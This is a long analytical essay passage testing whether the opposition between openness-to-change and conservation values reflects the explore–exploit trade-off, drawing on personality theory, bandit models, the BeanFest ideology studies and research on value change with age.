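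DeYoung gives the example of a hungry man who opens his refrigerator and finds nothing he is willing to eat. He still has the goal and knows other ways to reach it, such as going to a restaurant or a grocery store. Losing his job would be a bigger mismatch, because it can invalidate goals and beliefs that have organised his life for years, and then he has to create new ones.

Most of these stages run at the same time, but DeYoung draws them as a cycle because people can rarely carry out more than one action at once. The same limit underlies both the conflicts Schwartz describes within single acts and the bandit learner's problem.

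The theory divides the system into mechanisms and contents. The mechanisms run the cycle and are the same in everyone, but differences in their settings from person to person produce traits. Extraversion, for example, reflects how strongly someone responds to rewards, and neuroticism reflects how readily uncertainty sets off a defensive reaction. The contents, which DeYoung calls characteristic adaptations, are the goals, interpretations and strategies a person has picked up in their particular life. Being a trial lawyer is a characteristic adaptation, unlike being argumentative, which is a trait.

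### Why a goal-seeking system must also explore

No goal-seeking system can predict everything. When a person's prediction fails, more answers to "What is happening?" and "What should I do?" become plausible. DeYoung calls this uncertainty psychological entropy. It is threatening because the person may be in danger or unable to reach their goal, but also promising because the unknown may hold a reward or useful information. DeYoung thinks the unknown is the only class of stimuli that is innately both threatening and promising.

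He infers that people have two basic needs. They need to keep pursuing their goals despite disturbances, and they need to explore so that they can fit new information into what they already know. Each need depends on the other, because a system that can't change will eventually stop functioning if its environment changes enough, and a system that drops its plans at every surprise won't reach its goals.

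Two very broad traits reflect how strongly people's mechanisms serve these needs. Stability, which conscientiousness, agreeableness and low neuroticism share, protects goals, interpretations and strategies from disruption by impulses. Plasticity, which extraversion and Openness/Intellect share, is the tendency to explore. DeYoung defines exploring as creating new goals, interpretations and strategies. He and two colleagues compared the traits with people's reports of 400 behaviours. People high in Stability reported less of almost every behaviour related to that trait, such as losing their temper or going without sleep, while people high in Plasticity reported more of almost every behaviour related to theirs, such as going to public lectures or telling jokes.

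DeYoung also proposes a biological basis, linking Stability to serotonin and Plasticity to dopamine, both chemicals that adjust how brain circuits work. In *The neuromodulator of exploration* (2013), he argues that dopamine's general function is to promote exploration, which it does through two groups of neurons. One group codes the value of specific rewards and mainly affects extraversion. The other codes salience, responds to signs that information is worth having, and mainly affects Openness/Intellect. An editorial on the collection containing this paper, *Dopaminergic foundations of personality and individual differences*, praises the framework but warns that dopamine doesn't correspond to any single trait. The settings also aren't fixed at birth. *Social Determinants of Inter-Individual Variability and Vulnerability*, a review, proposes that social experience shifts the balance between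 exploration and exploitation by changing dopamine function, and mentions that dominant mice explore less.

Only part of this is exploration in the bandit sense. A woman who goes to a party because she knows she will enjoy it is exploiting in a bandit problem, but DeYoung would count her choice towards extraversion because she is responding to a specific reward. The salience neurons are a better match for bandit exploration. DeYoung's exploration can also produce new goals, whereas a bandit learner's objective never changes. If the newcomer tries the café next door and decides that she would rather spend her lunch hours running, she has adopted a new goal instead of finding a better way to meet her old one. The fourth test is therefore hard to apply, because it requires both sides to serve one objective.

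Plasticity also does poorly on the third test. DeYoung says that people high in it explore even when their situation is predictable enough that they don't need to, and that some seek the unknown as an end in itself. That sounds like a taste for the unknown, and nothing in his definition makes it shrink as the horizon shortens. That taste could still respond to the horizon in practice, but the theory gives no formula for how much. *Integrating Cybernetic Big Five Theory with the free energy principle (2021)* proposes to supply formal models from a general mathematical account of how complex systems persist despite the tendency towards disorder.

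### Two dimensions instead of one

Unlike Schwartz's two poles, DeYoung's traits are separate dimensions. The opposite of Stability is instability and the opposite of Plasticity is rigidity, so a person can be high or low in both.

When people rate themselves, Stability and Plasticity correlate positively. DeYoung attributes this to rater bias, because the correlation typically disappears when researchers combine ratings from several informants. A man who thinks well of himself will call himself both reliable and imaginative, but his friends need not share that bias. Borg and Bardi's uncorrected value ratings had a similar pattern. In both fields, then, whether the two dimensions appear positively correlated, unrelated or negatively correlated depends partly on how researchers handle a person's general tendency to give high ratings.

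The same bias might have created the two broad traits by making separate traits appear to go together. DeYoung, Edward Chou, Ming Him Tai and Boris Mlačić tested this in *Are the Metatraits Fact or Artifact?*, using self-reports, peer reports and samples from more than one culture. According to *Stability and Plasticity*, Pham's announcement from DeYoung's university, they found strong evidence that the traits are not just statistical artefacts. The result would be more convincing if it came from researchers with no stake in the theory. Even if the traits exist, Plasticity could still be something other than exploration.

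Protecting and exploring can be independent even though a single choice forces people to do one or the other. A small extension of the softmax rule shows how. Suppose the learner has the same estimates as before, 0.7 and 0.5, but hasn't tested the second option. The temperature determines how often she chooses something other than the option that looks best. The extension adds a bonus of 0.3 to any option she hasn't tested. The table shows how often she takes the untested option.

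| | No bonus | Bonus of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.1 | 12% | 73% |
| Temperature 1 | 45% | 52% |

A low temperature roughly corresponds to Stability, and the bonus to Plasticity. The analogy is loose because impulses, not random noise, usually disrupt people's plans. The learner with a high temperature and no bonus chooses the untested option almost half the time, but not because it is untested. The learner with a low temperature and a bonus also explores a lot, but deliberately.

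On this model, Schwartz's dimension would have to be the bonus alone, with conservation at the low end. Conservation would then be the same as low Plasticity, with no contribution from Stability. This can be checked against the correlations between traits and values.

### Where values belong

DeYoung holds that values can be either settings or contents. He counts a value as a trait if it concerns something found in every culture, and cites Schwartz's work on this point. Valuing honesty, for example, is a trait. But he counts a person's explicit ranking of her values, such as a claim that honesty is her highest value, as a characteristic adaptation, because the values she includes and their order are partly specific to her.

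The opposition between openness and conservation appears most clearly in centred scores, which are closer to a ranking than raw ratings are. The evidence for the opposition therefore comes mainly from the measure that looks more like learned content. This is a difficulty for the claim, which holds only if the opposition reflects how a general mechanism is set.

Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi (2015), in *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, make a different distinction, in which traits describe what people tend to do and values describe what they think is important. Someone who isn't creative can still value creativity, perhaps because of her upbringing. The paper combines 60 studies to measure how closely traits and values are correlated. These are the main correlations between values and openness to experience, corrected for measurement error.

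| Value | Correlation with openness to experience | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.52 | 27% |
| Stimulation | 0.36 | 13% |
| Universalism | 0.33 | 11% |
| Security | −0.24 | 6% |
| Conformity | −0.27 | 7% |
| Tradition | −0.31 | 10% |

The correlations have the signs the claim predicts, but their sizes support it less well. Stimulation, the value most directly concerned with novelty, correlates only slightly more strongly with the trait than universalism, which is about tolerance and concern for everyone. An interest in ideas would explain this pattern at least as well as a readiness to try uncertain options.

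The strongest correlation may also be somewhat too high. Parks-Leduc and colleagues warn that the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which 18 of the studies used, contains trait-like descriptions that probably inflate the correlations. For example, its portrait of an original thinker closely matches the item "Is original, comes up with new ideas" in the Big Five Inventory, a widely used trait questionnaire. The problem with the negative correlations is that at least 28 of the studies adjusted for each person's average rating. Like centring, this adjustment can make a trait that only raises self-direction appear to lower tradition.

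Agreeableness correlates with conformity at 0.26 and with tradition at 0.22. Since agreeableness is part of Stability, conservation seems to combine somewhat low Plasticity with somewhat high Stability, so it doesn't match one end of either of DeYoung's dimensions. But agreeableness correlates more strongly with benevolence (0.61), so these links may reflect getting along with people more than protecting goals in general.

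In another meta-analysis, *Motivational Basis of Personality Traits*, Fischer and Boer also found systematic links between traits and values among 9,935 participants from 14 countries. The links varied with how threatening conditions were in a country, as measured by scarce resources, ecological danger and restrictive institutions. If a trait and a value both reflected one universal setting, the link between them should be about equally strong everywhere. The variation suggests that circumstances affect how closely people's values follow their temperament, which fits better with values being at least partly learned.

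### Do conservatives overfit?

Hoey and MacKinnon (2019), in *Conservatives Overfit, Liberals Underfit*, connect a learning problem to political belief more directly. In statistics, a model overfits when it follows random variation in its data too closely, and underfits when it follows the data too loosely to capture real patterns. Suppose two people expect any café near an office to be about a 6, and their first lunch at a new one is a 9. The first person moves her estimate a tenth of the way from 6 to 9, to 6.3, and the second moves hers nine tenths of the way, to 8.7. If the next lunch is a 4, their estimates become about 6.1 and 4.5. The first person will be slow to notice if the café changes cooks, while the second will notice at once but predict tomorrow's lunch poorly.

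Hoey and MacKinnon argue that any agent with limited computing power faces a choice when its world becomes too complex to model. It can trust its predictions and discount the evidence (an "L" agent, in their terms), or loosen its predictions and trust the evidence (a "C" agent).

BayesAct applies this idea in a model of artificial agents that combine explicit reasoning with culturally shared feelings about people and actions. The less certain an agent is about the facts, the more it relies on the feelings. In one simulation, a child receives a phone that she thinks is 80% likely to be bad. She also feels that she is a good person and that good people have good things. When the model combines these feelings with her initial estimate, the probability that the phone is bad drops to 34%. If her feeling about herself is less definite, it drops only to 64%. "L" agents rely more on the shared feelings,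 and "C" agents rely more on explicit reasoning and observation.

The argument extending this to politics is brief and weak. Hoey and MacKinnon expect groups of "C" agents to be individualistic and therefore to need authority to keep order. They then cite the social psychologist Robert Bales, who reported a correlation between accepting authority and conservative beliefs. They only suggest the political conclusion, and supporting it would require experiments on how liberals and conservatives learn.

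Even if Hoey and MacKinnon are right about politics, their proposal fits the claim about values badly. In BayesAct, the "L" agents, the supposed liberals, follow shared expectations, which is typical of conformity and tradition in Schwartz's theory. Hoey and MacKinnon also write that exploration and exploitation are in a sense reversed in their model, where an agent exploits by going along with its group and explores by deviating from it to find something better for itself. That seems to make the "C" agents the explorers. But Hoey and MacKinnon also expect more exploration in diverse groups, which suit "L" agents, so the model doesn't clearly predict which side explores more.

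Overfitting also differs from exploring too little, because it depends on how much weight people give to evidence rather than which evidence they seek. For example, two people could eat the same lunches in the same order and still differ in how much they revise their opinions.

### When new learning overwrites old

The stability–plasticity dilemma is the problem of how much new evidence should change what a system has already learned. Stephen Grossberg identified it in 1987 as a fundamental challenge for systems that process information, and DeYoung took the names of his two traits from Grossberg. In artificial neural networks, learning something new can destroy what the network learned earlier.

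A network with two adjustable weights shows how learning one lesson can undo part of another. Its output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, and both weights start at zero. Lesson A requires an output of 1 when both inputs are 1. Training raises the two weights equally until each is 0.5. Lesson B requires an output of 0 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training now lowers *w*₁ to 0 and leaves *w*₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0. The network has learned B, but its answer to A has fallen from 1 to 0.5.

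The two lessons are compatible, since weights of 0 and 1 would satisfy both. The network loses A because the training on B includes no examples of A. One remedy is to penalise changes to the weights. If moving *w*₁ away from 0.5 counts as heavily as an error on B, *w*₁ settles at 0.25 and the network is wrong by 0.25 on both lessons. Another remedy is to keep repeating A while teaching B, which produces weights that satisfy both. Protecting old knowledge by resisting change therefore leaves errors that rehearsal can avoid, at least when the network has the capacity for both lessons.

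This dilemma and the exploration problem can occur separately. The network above made no choices, so it had nothing to explore. A bandit learner who tallies each option's successes and failures faces the exploration problem, but trying one option never erases her record of another.

I don't think conservation is more like protecting what one has learned than like exploitation, because the two would lead to different behaviour when information is free.

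## The bean game: do conservatives explore less?

In 2004 the psychologists Russell Fazio, J. R. Eiser and Natalie Shook published BeanFest, a computer game in which players learn what unfamiliar objects do by trying them. Shook and Fazio later used it to test whether political conservatives explore less than liberals.

### Thirty-six beans

The player sees one bean at a time and accepts or declines it. *Political ideology, exploration of novel stimuli, and attitude formation* (Shook and Fazio, 2009) describes a version with 36 beans, which range from round to oblong and have between one and ten speckles. Accepting a good bean adds 10 points and accepting a bad one takes 10 away. If the player declines, her score stays the same and she learns nothing about the bean. She starts with 50 points, wins a dollar if she reaches 100, loses 50 cents if she falls to zero, and in either case starts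 again at 50. Each bean comes up three times, for a total of 108 choices. Afterwards she sees all the beans again and says whether each is good or bad.

Each bean is a small bandit problem, with an unknown option (accept) and a known one that always gives zero points (decline). Suppose the player thinks an untried bean has a probability *q* of being good. At the bean's last showing, she can't use what she learns later, so she should accept only if *q* is above 1/2. With two showings left, accepting gives an average of 20*q* − 10 points now and a probability *q* of gaining another 10 later, so she should accept if *q* is above 1/3. With all three showings left, the threshold is 1/4. A player who thinks good and bad beans are equally common should therefore try every bean the first time she sees it. The first try gives zero points on average, and accepting the good beans at their two later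 showings brings her expected total to 10 points per bean.

This assumes that she remembers every bean, which is hard because Shook and Fazio chose the beans so that no simple rule, such as "more speckles are better", would separate good from bad. Players can also guess a bean's effect from beans that look like it, since similar beans tend to have similar effects, whereas the payoffs of the textbook gambler's machines are unrelated.

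A more important difference is that the game has no good familiar option to go back to. A player who declines a new bean does nothing, so the game compares exploring with abstaining. Accepting also risks a loss that declining avoids, so a player may decline because she dislikes the risk, even if she understands what she could learn.

### What Shook and Fazio found

The players were 58 psychology students with an average age of 19. After the game, in what looked like a separate study, they responded to 13 political statements on issues such as abortion and placed themselves on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Shook and Fazio combined the two measures, which correlated at 0.59.

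| Measure in the game | Correlation with conservatism |
|---|---|
| Beans accepted, whole game | −0.30 |
| Beans accepted, first showing | −0.27 |
| Beans accepted, second showing | −0.27 |
| Beans accepted, third showing | −0.25 |
| Overall learning | 0.08 |
| Learning bad beans better than good ones | 0.28 |

More conservative players accepted fewer beans, but politics accounted for only about 9% of the variation. With so few players, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to −0.52. Shook and Fazio ran this study because they had unexpectedly found a similar correlation of −0.25 in an earlier bean study.

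On average, players correctly classified 69% of the bad beans and 60% of the good ones, and this gap was wider among conservatives. Shook and Fazio attribute the wider gap to sampling. A player who wrongly thinks a bean is good accepts it and discovers the mistake, but one who wrongly thinks a bean is bad avoids it and never finds out. Consistent with this, players who accepted more beans had a much smaller gap (a correlation of −0.60), and once Shook and Fazio controlled for acceptance, the link between conservatism and the gap fell from 0.28 to a non-significant 0.13. In the 2004 experiments, telling players what declined beans would have done shrank the gap until it was no longer statistically detectable, which also fits this explanation.

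However, conservatives did not learn less overall. Part of their gap may come from how they classified beans they had never tried. A player who calls every unfamiliar bean bad gets all the bad ones right without learning anything about them. Shook and Fazio say that conservatives "overestimated the number of negative beans in the world", as such a player would.

### Exploration, risk or pessimism

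At least three differences between players could produce these results. Conservatives might care less about learning for later, which is the only one of the three that is a difference in exploration. Or they might dislike losses more or expect more of the beans to be bad.

Pessimism alone can have a large effect. A player who expects 30% of the beans to be good should try each one at first sight, because 30% is above the threshold of 1/4. A player who expects 20% should decline them all, even if both players have the same attitude to risk and to information. Shook and Fazio cite research in which conservatives see the world as more dangerous, so pessimism is a plausible explanation.

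By a bean's third and final showing, players can no longer use anything they learn from it in the game. Players who differed only in their interest in learning should then treat an untried bean alike, yet the correlation barely changed across the three showings. This weakly favours risk or pessimism over exploration as the explanation. The evidence is weak because cautious players also know fewer good beans to accept by that stage, and the reported figures combine tried and untried beans.

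A better test would measure ideology in a version of the game that shows the result whether or not the player accepts, so that players learn just as much when they decline. If conservatives still accept fewer beans, exploration can't explain the difference. In *BeanFest*, a guide for other researchers, Fazio says his laboratory now typically uses this version. It suits the laboratory's current interest in how people judge new beans that resemble both good and bad ones, but it also means that much of the later research with the game studies learners who don't face the exploration problem.

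### Beans and stocks

In *Of deadly beans and risky stocks*, Fiagbenu, Proch and Kessler (2021; first online 2019) argued that the result depended on the use of beans. They suspected that conservatives were responding to the physical threat of bad food, and that liberals would be more cautious than conservatives if the threat were financial.

*New study suggests conservatives are no more fearful or threat-sensitive than liberals* (Dolan, 2020) describes an experiment in which 240 undergraduates played one of two games, assigned at random. In one, players ate beans to gain energy and "died" at zero points. In the other, StockFest, the same shapes stood for stocks and players went bankrupt at zero. In the bean game, the more conservative students were more cautious and learned the bad beans better than the good ones, as in the 2009 study. In StockFest, the more liberal students were more cautious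 and had the larger gap between how well they learned the bad stocks and the good ones.

This is strong evidence that the framing matters, because players were randomly assigned a framing and the rest of the game hardly changed. If conservatives simply placed less weight on learning for later, calling the beans "stocks" should not have reversed the result.

Shook and Fazio, now with Ruisch, replied in 2020 in *Of Unbiased Beans and Slanted Stocks*. They point out that the 2009 game involved only points, not eating, illness or death, so a fear of bad food is unlikely to explain the original result. They also argue that people come to a stock game with opinions about stocks. To check this, they asked 335 online workers to rate 25 things, including potatoes and theme parks, and to place themselves on a nine-point political scale. Conservatism correlated at 0.39 with liking the stock market and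 at 0.24 with liking stocks. Its correlation with liking beans was 0.09, which was not statistically significant.

The reply is convincing about the original instructions and plausible about stocks. *On the nature of ideological beliefs systems*, Fiagbenu's doctoral thesis (2022), even strengthens it with American survey data showing that liberals regard the stock market as more dangerous than conservatives do. But Ruisch and his colleagues didn't run the game again. Their raters were online workers, whereas the stock players were students at a German university, and nobody measured whether a player's opinion of stocks predicted how many she accepted.

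Their explanation also makes the original finding harder to interpret. If liking stocks makes conservatives accept more of them, then expectations can affect how much players accept in this game. Ruisch and colleagues note that earlier experiments increased acceptance by leading players to expect good beans. Conservatives might therefore have accepted fewer beans in 2009 because they were more pessimistic about unfamiliar things in general.

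The remaining finding is a modest tendency for conservatives to accept fewer beans, which appeared in two neutral games and in the critics' own survival version. But opinions about the subject matter seem able to reverse this tendency, so it would be a poor guide to most choices outside a laboratory, where people usually have opinions about what they are choosing.

*The cognitive and perceptual correlates of ideological attitudes* provides separate evidence linking conservatism to caution. In fast decisions with no political content, politically conservative people needed more evidence before committing to an answer. This habit differs from avoiding beans, and in one respect is the opposite, because caution means taking in more information before deciding in a speeded task but less in the bean game. Someone could have both habits because they dislike mistakes, without having any particular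 attitude to exploration.

### Politics as a stand-in for values

None of these players answered Schwartz's questionnaire. Political conservatism differs from conservation values, and it combines social and economic attitudes that can relate to other traits in opposite ways. In nine national surveys in the United States, Fiagbenu found that social conservatives reported more fear of things like snakes, heights and the dark than social liberals did, but that economic conservatives reported less fear than economic liberals. A single liberal–conservative scale averages over this difference. It also includes views about taxes and markets, which have no obvious connection with how much someone values custom or safety.

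If conservatism correlated at 0.4 with conservation values and at −0.3 with accepting beans, the correlation between conservation values and accepting beans could still be anything from −0.99 to 0.75, so the first two correlations tell us little about the third. If the values were related to the game only through conservatism, the third correlation would be 0.4 × −0.3, or −0.12. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result with a correlation that small, a study would need about 540 players, more than nine times as many as Shook and Fazio had.

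### Testing values and traits directly

No published study seems to have measured both Schwartz's values and behaviour in a bandit task in the same adults. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because such a study would be the most direct test of whether openness to change goes with exploration.

The most closely related results are about risk. In a paper on cybersecurity, Weinstein reports that people with stronger conservation values are less inclined to take risks online, and those with stronger openness values more inclined. Both associations are in the direction the claim predicts, but a person who clicks on a suspicious link isn't necessarily trying to learn anything. Risk tolerance, which some of Schwartz's items cover, would produce the same result.

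Researchers have had little success linking personality traits to behaviour in bandit tasks. In a conference poster, *Predicting personality from representations of uncertainty in the brain*, Houser, Berkman and Zeithamova (2024) report no relationship between personality and behaviour in a bandit task. They suggest that brain signals during the task may still vary with personality, but this finding is more tentative than a difference in people's choices would be.

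Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, tested whether exploration tasks measure anything stable. They used three standard tasks and estimated each person's strategy by fitting a mathematical model to their choices. When people repeated a task, the new estimates agreed only poorly to moderately with the first ones. Estimates of the same strategy from different tasks hardly correlated. Witte and colleagues think simpler models can improve this, and conclude that exploration is measurable across tasks, but they found no link to personality.

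Unreliable measures make real correlations look smaller. Suppose the true correlation between a trait and exploration is 0.3, and the reliabilities are 0.4 for the task and 0.8 for the questionnaire. Researchers would then expect to observe a correlation of only 0.3 × √(0.4 × 0.8), or about 0.17, which a small study could easily miss. The null results therefore don't rule out a modest link. But the lack of agreement between tasks is a problem in itself for the idea that one general setting governs how much a person explores. If a person's exploration in one simple game only weakly predicts her exploration in another, it is unlikely to be a good predictor of whether she would move abroad.

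Dubourg (2026) nonetheless proposes that a tendency to explore the unknown and tolerate uncertainty underlies openness to experience. The theory is meant to explain why people high in openness are more likely to visit museums, enjoy imaginary worlds, get vaccinated and volunteer. Such a tendency could influence many behaviours even if it is too weak to detect in one short game. But the theory is easy to confirm if such varied behaviours all count as exploration. It isn't obvious, for example, that someone who volunteers regularly at the same food bank is exploring anything. Bandit tasks cover a narrow range of behaviour but define exploration more clearly, and so far their results don't support the theory.

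Prinsloo and Lew (2021), in *Openness to change and conservation in value-laden decisions*, did use Schwartz's values, but they measured the quality of reasoning. They gave 204 South African managers two dilemmas, including whether a mayor should hire 20 teachers or meet the demands of workers threatening to strike. The managers explained their choices in a paragraph, which Prinsloo and Lew scored for how many perspectives it distinguished and how well it connected them. Of the eight values they measured, only tradition correlated with the scores (−0.21 and −0.16). Comparisons between high and low scorers also favoured openness to change, but these are hard to trust because the paper lists 238 observations from the 204 managers. The managers had nothing to try out and no later choice in which to use what they learned, so the study may show something about how traditional managers justify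 decisions, but not whether they explore less.

### Liking both the new and the familiar

A tourism study measures preferences closer to those in the claim, though it relies entirely on self-reports. Blomstervik, Olsen and Tudoran (2026), in *Balancing novelty and familiarity*, asked 498 American adults about their openness and conservation values, and separately how much they like new things and familiar things on holiday. They left out questions about thrills, which helps separate a taste for novelty from a taste for risk.

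They then used a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of values. Choosing four groups was a judgement call, since one of the statistical criteria slightly favoured five. The table gives each group's average liking for novelty and familiarity on scales from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of sample | Novelty | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition-focused | 42% | 5.89 | 4.71 |
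| Stimulation-focused | 20% | 6.59 | 3.87 |
| Strong (high on both sets of values) | 21% | 6.61 | 4.61 |
| Weak (low on both) | 17% | 5.34 | 4.41 |

The first two groups differed in the way the claim predicts, but even tradition-focused people liked novelty more than familiarity. This may be partly because many people take holidays to get away from what they know. Liking novelty was also largely separate from liking familiarity, so someone who enjoys new places may enjoy returning to old ones as much as anyone else. A single choice can still involve a trade-off between novelty and familiarity, but a week's holiday can include both.

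The "strong" group is the most interesting for the claim, because its members rated both openness and conservation highly. Blomstervik and colleagues call its holiday preferences the most balanced of the four groups, but its gap between novelty and familiarity (2.00) is the second largest. A tendency to agree with most statements could explain some of the group's answers, but not all of them, because its members liked familiar things slightly less than the tradition-focused group did.

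This group also shows how subtracting each person's average rating can remove useful information. Blomstervik and colleagues centred the scores on the sample average, which preserves differences between high and low raters. On that scale, the strong group averages about 1.39 on conservation values and 0.94 on openness values. Subtracting the group's overall average of 1.16 would leave 0.22 on conservation and −0.22 on openness. The usual correction would therefore put these people on the conservation side with the tradition-focused group, even though they like novelty as much as the stimulation-focused group does.

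## Value change with age and the shrinking time horizon

Older people generally have less time left to use what they learn. Comparing people of different ages is therefore a rough way to vary that time, which none of the studies described so far did. If the opposition between openness to change and conservation expresses the exploration–exploitation trade-off, openness should fall and conservation should rise with age.

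Gopnik (2020), in *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, gives two reasons for learners to explore first and exploit later. As time passes, they know more and have less time left to use anything new.

These two reasons predict change at different ages. Suppose a person makes one big choice a year, such as whether to change jobs. By the bandit thresholds given earlier, she should try an unknown option unless the known one pays at least 86% of the time when she has 80 choices left, 81% when she has 40 left, and 59% when she has three left. The threshold falls by less than 5 points over the first 40 choices and by 22 points over the next 37. A shrinking horizon should therefore matter mostly late in life. (For small, frequent choices it should hardly matter at all, because even a 75-year-old can usually expect thousands more lunches.)

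Growing knowledge matters earlier in life than the shrinking time horizon. If the success rates of options are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* options that a person knows well has an average success rate of *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 50% for one option, 80% for four and 90% for nine. Someone with 40 choices left would, on average, have an option good enough to stop exploring after getting to know about five. On this reasoning, exploration should drop quickly in early adulthood and then level off.

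### Age and values

Schwartz reports that among about 35,000 people in 20 countries, age correlated positively with tradition (0.33), conformity (0.32) and security (0.26), and negatively with stimulation (−0.37), as the claim predicts.

Self-direction and hedonism fit the shrinking-horizon explanation less well. The definition of self-direction includes exploring, yet its correlation with age was only −0.08. The correlation for hedonism was −0.33, although a learner with few choices left has good reason to enjoy familiar pleasures.

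Schwartz offers three explanations for the age differences, none of which involves the value of information. The first is a cohort effect, in which people keep the values they form in adolescence, and older Europeans grew up with less money and safety than younger ones. If this fully explains the age differences, people's values don't change as they age.

The second explanation is physical ageing. As strength, memory and the senses decline, novelty becomes harder to cope with, and familiar ways of doing things are less demanding. Dulled senses would also explain the fall in hedonism. On this account values should depend on health, whereas on the horizon account they should depend on the number of years left. If a 40-year-old had a fatal illness that hadn't yet weakened her, only the horizon account would predict a shift towards conservation.

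The third explanation is life stage. Young adults have to prove themselves at work and start families, which rewards achievement and stimulation. By middle age, they have jobs and families to protect. Later, retirement and widowhood leave fewer chances to pursue excitement. This account ties changes in values to events, so parenthood and retirement are good tests of it.

| Explanation | When a first child is born | At retirement |
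|---|---|---|
| Cohort | No change | No change |
| Physical ageing | No sudden change | No sudden change, unless health fails |
| Life stage | Less stimulation, more security | Still more security and tradition |
| Shrinking horizon | No sudden change | No sudden change |
| Growing knowledge | More exploration, because the situation is new | More exploration, because the situation is new |

Evidence on parenthood is limited, but Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) reported that new mothers' priorities shift towards conservation values. Having a baby doesn't shorten a woman's remaining life, so this favours life stage over the shrinking time horizon as the explanation. Retirement would be an even better test. A new retiree may have twenty years to use what she learns about an unfamiliar way of living, so she should explore more if she behaves like a bandit learner, whereas Schwartz expects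 the opposite.

### Following the same people

Comparing age groups at one moment can't separate the effects of ageing from those of birth cohort. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues used two German studies that followed people born between about 1965 and 1978. The studies used different questionnaires, so the researchers first gave both questionnaires, along with Schwartz's 21 portraits, to 1,027 adults aged 30 to 50. The items mostly fell in the expected parts of Schwartz's circle, but the openness items were closer to stimulation and hedonism than to self-direction.

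One study surveyed highly educated peace activists six times between 1999 and 2017. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 1,209, which is probably the number of completed questionnaires, since the main analysis covers 242 people. The other study, the German Socio-Economic Panel, is a representative survey with 19,566 observations from 7,833 people. The table shows estimated average ratings at the start and end of each study.

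| Sample | Average age | Scale | Openness | Conservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace activists | 28 to 46 | 0 to 8 | 4.76 to 4.76 (4.58 midway) | 4.67 to 5.16 |
| Population, no tertiary education | 21 to 45 | 1 to 4 | 3.00 to 2.57 | 3.11 to 3.47 |
| Population, tertiary education | 21 to 45 | 1 to 4 | 3.16 to 2.73 | 3.16 to 3.56 |

Conservation rose in both studies, so cohort can't be the whole explanation. But the activists valued openness as much at 46 as at 28, even though they had 18 fewer years ahead of them. They had also come to value conservation more, so their openness and conservation didn't move like opposite ends of one dimension.

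In the population sample, most of the change came between the mid-twenties and the mid-thirties. By the last survey, openness had levelled off and conservation had begun to fall slightly. This timing fits an explanation based on growing knowledge much better than one based on a shrinking time horizon, which should have little effect at those ages.

It fits a life-stage explanation even better, because the panel's "conservation" items concern a happy partnership and having children, while its openness items concern seeing the world and fulfilling one's potential. The rise in conservation may therefore show little more than people starting families, even though having a first child is itself an unfamiliar experience. The timing is also weak evidence for this explanation. Conservation was already rising in 1990 among people without tertiary education, while the rise among the others wasn't yet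 statistically detectable, and people who study for longer tend to have children later. The evidence is weak because a model with separate trends for the two groups fitted the data worse than one with a shared trend.

The panel is also weak because 78% of its members answered only up to 2008 or only from 2010, so the curve partly combines answers from different people.

Smallenbroek and colleagues also summarise two studies that reach into old age. Over three years in New Zealand, Milfont, Milojev and Sibley found that openness fell steadily across adulthood, while conservation fluctuated around the ages of 37 and 64. Parenthood and retirement may explain those fluctuations, though three years is a short period from which to infer change across a lifetime. Over twelve years in the Netherlands, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi found that the youngest generation came to value both self-direction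 and security more, and stimulation less. Self-direction and security are on opposite sides of the supposed trade-off, so it does not easily explain why both rose.

### An experiment that changes the horizon

Researchers can shorten or lengthen a person's time horizon in a game by changing how many turns she has left, though they can't do the same with her years of life. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) used this approach in the horizon task, described in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*. The player chooses between two slot machines that pay up to 100 points, one of which pays more on average. Her first four choices are set by the game, which shows her either two results from each machine or one from one machine and three from the other. She then gets either one or six free choices, and she knows how many she has.

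When the player has one free choice left, she cannot use what she learns from it. If she picks the less-tested machine more often when she has six choices left, she is doing it to learn, which researchers call directed exploration. A like or dislike of unfamiliar machines should affect her choices in both kinds of game, so it largely cancels out when the two are compared. In random exploration, her choices become less consistent when she has more of them left, even when she has seen each machine twice and neither would teach her more than the other.

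Wilson and colleagues model these choices with the softmax rule plus a bonus for the less-tested machine, as in the earlier comparison with Stability and Plasticity. The bonus is measured in points, and the temperature is the noise in the player's decisions. Suppose the less-tested machine has given 8 fewer points on average. With no bonus and a temperature of 8, the player picks it 27% of the time. Adding a bonus of 8 points raises this to 50%, and doubling the temperature instead raises it to 38%.

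With six choices left, the Princeton students who played picked the less-tested machine about half the time when it had paid 8 points less. The bonus rose with the horizon in 25 of the 30 students analysed, and the noise rose in 28. This pattern satisfies the third of the four tests and is good evidence that people weigh the future usefulness of information. They don't do it perfectly, since the ideal player has a bonus of about 3 points with six choices left and no noise. The result also doesn't connect this ability to anyone's values.

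### Older players

In *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism*, Phelps, Frisvold and colleagues (2025) gave the task to 157 adults aged 65 to 74 and 141 aged 18 to 30. The older players gave the less-tested machine a smaller bonus, but like the younger players, they raised it when they had six choices left. In the longer games, their choices became less noisy than the younger players'. Overall they did just as well, picking the better machine 76.3% of the time, compared with 75.1% for the younger players.

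A 70-year-old with six choices left has the same horizon in this game as a 20-year-old, so age shouldn't change how a player who calculates well behaves. The older players also sought less information than the younger ones even with one choice left, when information was useless. That looks like a general reluctance to pick the less familiar machine. A defender of the claim could say that we should expect this reluctance if people follow their likings instead of calculating, because it could have grown over the years as exploring became less useful. Phelps and colleagues mention the related socioemotional selectivity theory, according to which people who sense that their time is short turn to goals that are immediate and certain. But declining abilities or a different upbringing could have produced the same reluctance.

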